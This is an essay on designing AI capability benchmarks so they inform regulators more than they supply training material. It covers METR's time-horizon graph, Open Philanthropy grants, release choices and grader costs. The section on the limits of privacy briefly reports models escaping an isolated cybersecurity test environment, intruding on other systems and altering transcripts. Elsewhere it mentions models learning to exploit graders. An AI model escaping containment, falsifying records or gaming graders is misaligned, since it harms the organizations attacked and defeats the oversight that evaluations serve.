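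Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the four who had no idea. He accepted that the world probably needs to see what AI can do, but he thought tests might create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred immediate efforts to put hard limits on capabilities.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive, but said his view depended on how much development of advanced agents the money would encourage or pay for. A $5 million project to train leading models on many game environments seemed bad to him, but training runs costing less than about $1 million seemed acceptable.

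Soares's objection affects the whole comparison of harms and benefits. A published test makes people safer only if someone acts on the scores, but developers can train on it either way. In one case where a company did act, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in May 2025, relying heavily on a planning trial that other developers would have found hard to train on. Some forum commenters are more pessimistic and doubt that any benchmark result will alarm people in power.

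The survey is good evidence that the funder was not acting against the opinion of its own field, but weaker evidence about the effects of publishing a particular test. Respondents were judging a draft programme, and Cotra had asked them to ignore whether the money could do more good elsewhere. They answered in late summer 2023, before anyone had seen developers turn an agent benchmark into training environments.

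### Whether METR's graph speeds up what it measures

METR's time horizon measures what models can do by how many hours the same work takes humans. The dispute over it is different, since METR keeps many of its tasks private and critics worry mainly about the graph.

A researcher who had built one of METR's tasks argued in 2026 that METR's graph works like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies began to treat that rate as a schedule because any company that moved more slowly would fall behind, and their investment helped make the prediction come true. AI companies might treat METR's trend the same way, in which case the graph would speed up AI even if nobody trained on METR's tasks. The researcher also thought that companies and investors get more use out of the graph than the public does, although governments seem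 to learn from it too.

Some investors noticed METR's measurements. In Sequoia's *2026*, partners at the venture capital firm called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR's doubling time of about seven months. They extended the trend to predict agents that could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034.

But Sequoia also pointed to coding agents that had become much more capable in the preceding weeks, so its partners had a reason for enthusiasm that didn't depend on METR. METR's data go back to 2019, while the graph appeared in March 2025, so publication can't have caused the original trend. By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Competition over the measure could have contributed to that, but it doesn't look like companies keeping to a published schedule.

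In a forum discussion, a METR researcher who was not speaking for METR accepted that it is hard to draw attention to the time horizon without adding to the hype. But the researcher argued that the public learned much more from the time-horizon graph than AI companies did. In the researcher's view, the companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and were openly pursuing it, while the public did not know that it might be possible within a few years.

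The researcher also said that if the graph's main effect were on investment in self-improving AI, one would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers to choose models by their time horizons, and leaked plans to set targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. METR had tried to limit the competition by not publishing a leaderboard and not colouring the graph's points by company. Someone writing as an employee of a leading lab added that hundreds of millions of people use these models, and that ordinary users neither know nor care about benchmark results.

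A company with internal data on AI development can see how quickly AI is improving without METR's help. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports, based partly on previously unpublished internal data, that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It thinks this trend could lead to a system that designs its own successor, though it does not regard this as inevitable.

The METR researcher's reply is less convincing about investors, who don't have those records. Most of the signs the researcher would expect concern developers and their customers, and companies usually keep their plans secret, so the lack of leaked targets is weak evidence. Neither side has estimated how much investment or government action the graph has produced. The reply explains persuasively why leading companies pursue self-improving AI, but the graph may still have made it easier for them to raise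 money.

### The Princeton grant

In May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of how well agents perform software engineering tasks, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. Karthik Narasimhan, one of the creators of SWE-bench, led the project. The grant was part of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call and made up about 4% of the $25 million the call paid out.

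The grant did not pay for the original SWE-bench, which was published in October 2023, a month before the call opened and seven months before the award. The SWE-bench paper acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation and Oracle.

SWE-bench Multimodal, published in October 2024, is the most likely product of the grant. Narasimhan is one of its authors, and Yang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy in the paper without naming the grant. Its 619 tasks come from 17 JavaScript projects, including mapping tools and website components, and include images in the issues or the tests. The researchers estimated that 6% of the tasks would take a programmer more than four hours. That meets the funder's request for some tasks lasting a few hours, but a fault in how a web page displays is hardly consequential in the sense the funder meant.

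Overlapping teams also thank Open Philanthropy in two later projects. One is SWE-smith, which Yang and colleagues created to supply training data. Open Philanthropy's call had excluded projects that mainly aimed to design better agents, and *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* lists work on more capable agents as out of scope. If the grant helped to pay for SWE-smith, money meant for measurement also produced training material. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether it did. Yang and colleagues also thank the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Narasimhan is not an author.

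The other project, *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the kind of test the funder had asked for. It had eight models write programs that competed in games such as poker and simulated tank combat. The models got a goal and starting files, and had to decide for themselves what to improve between rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but lost every round against a human expert's program. It won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of those that came right after a loss to another model.

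It is useful to know how badly 2025 models recovered from a poor plan. But CodeClash would also be convenient to train on, because a program decides the winner of every round and developers can choose opponents of different strengths. Yang and colleagues released the code and match records.

The Princeton grant drew criticism before any of these three papers appeared. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, the pseudonymous forum user defun (2024) complained that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. One was Narasimhan, whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents. Another was Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who had co-founded a company that makes an open-source coding agent. Open Philanthropy gave his university $547,452 for a benchmark of web tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work.

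At the webinar about the call, the presenter acknowledged that grantees would put some effort into building agents, because a poor agent would understate what a model can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement. His answer is reasonable for an agent built to run a test, but it would not cover a training collection like SWE-smith.

One commenter replied to the critics that a new benchmark adds little for developers looking for a target, since they can usually find another about as good. It may add a lot for people trying to understand what AI can do, because they have fewer substitutes. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grant, expecting most projects of this kind to disappoint.

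The distinction works well for SWE-bench Multimodal but less well for SWE-bench. Developers could easily have done without SWE-bench Multimodal because they already had SWE-bench, which had no close substitute among tests of language models when it appeared.

A third grant raises the same concern, although the critics did not discuss it. Open Philanthropy gave $739,866 to a team at the University of California, Berkeley, for a software benchmark made with the team's Repository2Environment (R2E) framework. The short name also appears in R2E-Gym, the collection used to train DeepSWE. The overlap shows a shared method but does not prove that the grant paid for R2E-Gym. A tool that turns code repositories into working environments can produce training tasks just as well as tests.

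Open Philanthropy broadened its approach in 2025. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* invited proposals for harder benchmarks, better evaluation methods, and ways to give outside evaluators access to models. Work on evaluation methods or access need not produce any new tasks.

### What a new test of each kind adds

Neither kind of test adds much for a leading developer if the only measure is the cost of replacing its tasks. A few hundred component questions are cheap to write. Whole tasks cost more each, but whole-task tests usually contain fewer of them. Twenty tasks at $20,000 each would cost $400,000, or 0.04% of the budget Anthropic reportedly discussed.

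A test adds much more when developers can learn from it how to make thousands of similar tasks. They already knew how to write questions with answers, so they learn little about producing training material from another component test. SWE-bench showed them how to turn public records of software work into tasks that a program could grade. The first whole-task test of a new kind can therefore speed up training more than another component test does, which is the opposite of what the claim about training implies. Developers get no such method from a whole-task test that depends on expert graders or a laboratory.

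Whole-task results are also more likely to attract investment. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so Sequoia could use its figures to forecast when AI would be able to do a day's or a year's work. Measuring in human time also makes the figures easy for officials to understand, so a funder can't easily use them to inform governments without also encouraging investors.

The comparison with developers' budgets is less reassuring for dangerous subjects. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to measure, such as coding and office work. Developers will get training tasks for that work whatever funders do. Weapon-making is outside that focus, so a published test could be a large share of the training material available to someone who wanted to retrain a downloaded model. That person could not openly commission tasks from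 a contractor, but could train on published questions and answers with modest computing power. Training on a whole-task laboratory test would require a laboratory. In dangerous subjects, then, the claim that component tests give developers more to train on is probably right.

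## Choosing a test design that informs more than it trains

A funder has good reason to keep every task private in weapons-related subjects, where published questions could help someone retrain a downloaded model. The choice is harder in other subjects, because publishing a test lets more people check and use it. With either kind of test, much of what developers can train on depends on the funder's choices about what to release, who grades, how to present the scores and when to stop using the test. These choices are easier once the funder knows which decision the test should inform.

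### The decision and the kind of test

Suppose a regulator plans to require outside inspections of companies whose AI agents can complete at least 10% of typical short research projects. An evaluator picks 29 projects at random and lets an agent try each one once. If the agent fails them all, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the agent's pass rate is below 10%. If it completes seven or more, the evaluator can say with the same confidence that the rate is above 10%. One to six successes would be inconclusive, and the regulator would have to pay for more projects.

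A funder should do this arithmetic before paying for a test, and drop the test if no plausible score would change the decision. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, for example, could not have put Claude Opus 4 in the company's high-risk zone, because the people without AI did too well. A small pilot might have revealed this.

The regulator in this example would act if a model succeeded, so it needs whole-task tests. An official who wants reassurance about a much weaker model could use a component test, as long as the model can't complete the task without the tested step. For a long series of models, a funder might pay for component tests of every model and whole-task tests of only those that score above a set level. This saves money, but the evaluator should sometimes run the whole task on a low scorer too, in case the model can finish by another route.

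### What to release

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes between tests that are fully public, public without the answers, open only to researchers, and closed. An agent test has more parts, and a funder can decide separately how open to make each one.

| Released | What outsiders can do | What developers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | compare models | a target, but no tasks |
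| Results for each task, without the tasks | recalculate the scores | little more |
| The method and a sample task | judge whether the test fits the risk | a recipe for similar tasks |
| All the tasks, without graders | look for faulty tasks | practice material, once they add a grader |
| Tasks, runnable settings and graders | repeat the whole test | a training environment |

Results for each task are worth publishing because outsiders can use them to find errors without seeing the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's time horizons from 26 models' results on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

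*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check for this bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

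Publishing a sample task helps readers understand a private test. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or something harder. A single example would have helped, while keeping many of the benefits of privacy.

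Publishing task descriptions is riskier, because a developer can use them to commission similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR had also published descriptions of the collection those tasks came from. A company could hire contractors to write more tasks on the same topics and train on them, and passing even one or two extra METR tasks would noticeably raise its model's time horizon. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this. Most of the tasks in that range involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which developers have other reasons to train on.

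Copying a test's format is practical. Revelo's *How we built our tasks* describes 80 new private tasks that follow the formats of four existing coding benchmarks. Revelo uses them for testing, but a contractor could write training tasks in the same way. A funder can prevent this by withholding even the test's description, but must then ask everyone to trust that the test measures something relevant.

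### The limits of privacy

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways a model can reach the right answer without the ability an evaluator wants to measure. It may have trained on the test item, on the document behind the item, on news of the outcome it is asked to predict, or on so many items with the same pattern that it can skip the reasoning. It may also find the answer during the test, in leftover files or on the web. Keeping the tasks private prevents only training on the test items themselves.

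Cutting off internet access helps against the last of these, but Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organizations' systems. Investigators found altered transcripts, so the evaluator needs a separate record of what crossed that environment's boundary.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* illustrates the second problem. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using documentation and a copy it can run. Epoch AI released 22 of the 25 programs and kept three private. But the tasks use open-source programs, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain most of the results.

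Private tasks are also expensive to make in large numbers. *HCAST*, METR's main collection of longer tasks, labels each task as fully private, public without its solution, public with its solution, or easy to memorize. A contributor recalls in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR could not be sure whether someone had reused a "private" task elsewhere.

Only 32 of the 170 tasks in METR's original study were fully private HCAST tasks. One of the study's authors said that using only those 32 would make the error bars on the trend about 6.9 times as wide. The smaller number of tasks accounts for a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. The remaining factor of three comes from losing the older models, which couldn't do any of the 32. METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people, and the author said there wasn't enough time to write 170 good private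 tasks.

An evaluator must also protect its tasks from attackers and from the companies that run the models. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. When it tests an open-weight model on private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to keep any data.

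An evaluator can check whether keeping tasks private makes a difference by comparing scores on public and private tasks. *GIM* (2026) did this for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two sets of scores, with no model doing suspiciously well on the public tasks. If only one model had trained on the public tasks, it should have stood out, but an advantage shared by every model might not have. The comparison also needs enough private tasks. MirrorCode has only three private programs, so it could reveal only a very large gap.

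A private test can still reward the wrong abilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates six AI companies competing on 13 benchmarks. In the simulation, hiding the tasks and their weights brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, not a forecast.

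Secrecy also makes results harder to trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. A funder can reduce this problem by agreeing on disclosure rights before testing begins. When METR assessed Anthropic, it had the right to say whether the company had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they know how much of the case depends on it.

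### Who grades

Programs are the cheapest graders, but a published one is also the most useful to a developer for training, because the developer can run it thousands of times. Human grading gives developers no such program, but human graders may disagree. An evaluator can measure the disagreement by having a second person grade some of the attempts without seeing the first grade.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests having AI systems' work judged by people who already judge the same kind of work by humans. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, judges mark every answer twice, using detailed rubrics, and discuss disputed marks. Google had its AI system's answers marked the same way. Journals' peer reviewers or the judges of fiction contests could judge AI work in a similar way. A funder would then not have to invent a standard, but some academic fields are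 already short of reviewers, and the funder might have to pay for their time.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human engineers agreed with AI agents in 74% of cases on the kinds of fault the agents had identified in the benchmark's tasks, which gives some idea of how far to trust language models as graders. An evaluator who uses a model grader should have people regrade a sample every time. If the model's grades rise from one AI system to the next while the human grades stay level, the systems have probably learned to exploit the grader.

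Money can bias any of these graders. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that evaluators may be paid by the companies they assess or may sell them services. Independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for such work, including limits on pay that depends on the result and rules on when to step aside.

### How to present the results

METR keeps many of its tasks private mainly to protect the measurement. Leaving out a leaderboard and company colours draws less attention to the race between companies, but readers can still rank the models because METR names each one and gives its horizon. A METR researcher, speaking personally, has mentioned more drastic options, such as publishing less often, seeking less publicity or building a worse benchmark, but found none appealing for now.

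By contrast, Epoch AI maintains a public leaderboard for MirrorCode, even though METR helped develop the test and funded it with a grant. The leaderboard helps buyers and officials compare models, but it also increases competition over the score.

Stating a test's limits clearly matters as much as the format. METR states its 16-hour limit alongside the results and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, so a company can't suppress a disappointing result for a released model.

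Readers may still ignore the warnings. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the time-horizon study's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise its measurements are. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. If newspapers and investors quote only the middle figure, the evaluator could make the range the headline result.

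Evaluators should also state how much computation and help a model received. Angulo and colleagues found this information in only 13% of the documents they examined.

### When to stop using a test

A test becomes less informative as models pass more of it. In a common statistical model of test scores, the information from one pass-or-fail task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.02 when *p* is 98%, so about 13 tasks with a 98% chance of passing provide as much information as one with a 50% chance.

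METR's shortest tasks now provide little information about Claude Opus 4.6. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that the model succeeded 98% of the time on 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. This adds almost nothing to what we know from its 94% success rate on tasks that take people 16 minutes to about an hour. Tasks also become less informative once models have seen them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that much of the useful information in an ageing benchmark comes from the few tasks that are still hard and that models haven't seen.

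If a test stays in use too long, the leading models all score near the top, and small differences between them start to depend on faulty tasks. A funder can therefore set a rule in advance for retiring the test, such as 18 months after release or when the best model passes 80% of the tasks, whichever comes first. The exact numbers matter less than writing them down before anyone has a favourite result to protect. Retirement interrupts the comparison with older models, so the evaluator should run some models on both the old test and its replacement.

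The evaluator could then publish the retired tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends releasing detailed results and accepts that evaluators may need to delay publication. Releasing tasks after a delay lets outsiders check past decisions, and by then the tasks are probably too easy to help the leading developers much.

A trial that runs only once doesn't need a rule for when to retire it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI help, METR didn't have to recruit people willing to work without it.

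The pilot leaves developers with one task, which is too little to train on. If METR released hundreds like it, they would make good training material, because a program can score them by timing a script. The trial's small scale also limits its conclusion, since the speedup might be very different on other research tasks or with a later model. If the participants' results vary widely, the trial may be inconclusive even for this task and model.

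### Four proposals for $2 million

Suppose the regulator who is considering inspections asks four groups for proposals and offers $2 million for each. The proposals and prices are invented, and the prices exclude the cost of running the models.

| Proposal | What the money buys | Rank without a good model grader | Rank with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question set | 2,000 questions about research at $1,000 each | 3 | 4 |
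| Public whole-task suite, graded by programs | 500 projects at $3,000 each, plus $500,000 for settings and graders | 4 | 3 |
| Private whole-task suite, graded by people | 500 projects at $3,000 each, plus ten evaluations at $50,000 each | 1 | 2 |
| One-off uplift trial | 150 researchers for two weeks each, half with a new model and half with an older one | 2 | 1 |

If a human expert takes about an hour to grade an attempt and charges $100, grading one attempt at each of the 500 private projects costs $50,000. A training pass with 64 rollouts per project needs 32,000 grades, which would cost $3.2 million and take 100 full-time graders eight weeks.

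Training needs 64 times as many grades as testing, whatever the price. A high price discourages training because developers have cheaper alternatives. For $3.2 million, a developer could buy 1,600 ordinary tasks at $2,000 each, with reusable automatic graders. But the regulator has few other ways to learn whether an agent can do the research.

Human grading protects less well against training by imitation. Pan and colleagues improved a model this way with only 491 successful rollouts. If one attempt in five succeeds, a developer could collect that many by having people grade about 2,455 attempts, which would cost $245,500 at $100 per attempt.

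Without a good model grader, the private suite ranks first because the regulator can test ten models with it and developers get almost nothing to train on. The trial, which ranks second, measures what researchers achieve, but with only two models. The regulator learns little from the question set about whether an agent can finish a project, though the set also gives developers little training material they couldn't easily write themselves.

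The public suite ranks last because it gives every developer 500 training environments and a method for making more. This ranking holds only if developers don't already have many tasks like these. If they do, publishing the suite adds little, and it should rank above the question set.

Now suppose that a model can grade the projects nearly as well as people, for $1 per attempt. Grading a training pass would then cost $32,000. Developers still don't have the private projects, but they could commission 500 similar ones for $1.5 million. Buying the projects and grading ten training passes would cost about $1.8 million instead of $33.5 million.

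An imperfect grader may be good enough for testing before it is good enough for training. Suppose the grader correctly accepts 95% of successes but also accepts 5% of failures. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, about 72% of the attempts the grader accepts are failures, so training on them would mostly reinforce mistakes. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, only about 7% of the accepted attempts are failures. In both cases, an evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the overall score.

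Once the grader is good enough for training, the trial ranks first. Practice on similar projects could raise scores on the private suite without an equal improvement in real research, while the trial still measures what people get done. The trial's lead is small, and a regulator that needs a result for every new model should still prefer the private suite. Model grading would save the private suite almost $500,000 over ten evaluations, enough to pay for 165 more projects. The public suite now ranks above the question set because developers could train on such projects without it, and the regulator would learn more from it than from the question set.

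Computing costs could change these figures. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild one of MirrorCode's programs, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At that price, 32,000 rollouts would cost about $8 million, more than twice as much as having people grade them. Very long tasks are expensive to train on even with a free grader. However, a developer that runs its own models pays less than the public price.

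Both whole-task suites have 500 projects and the same price, but without a good model grader, one ranks first and the other last. Most of that difference comes from whether the tasks are released and how much they cost to grade. The order of the two public proposals depends on whether developers could already make similar tasks. The choice between whole tasks and components has its largest effect on what the regulator learns. The question set never ranks above third because only completed projects would trigger inspections.
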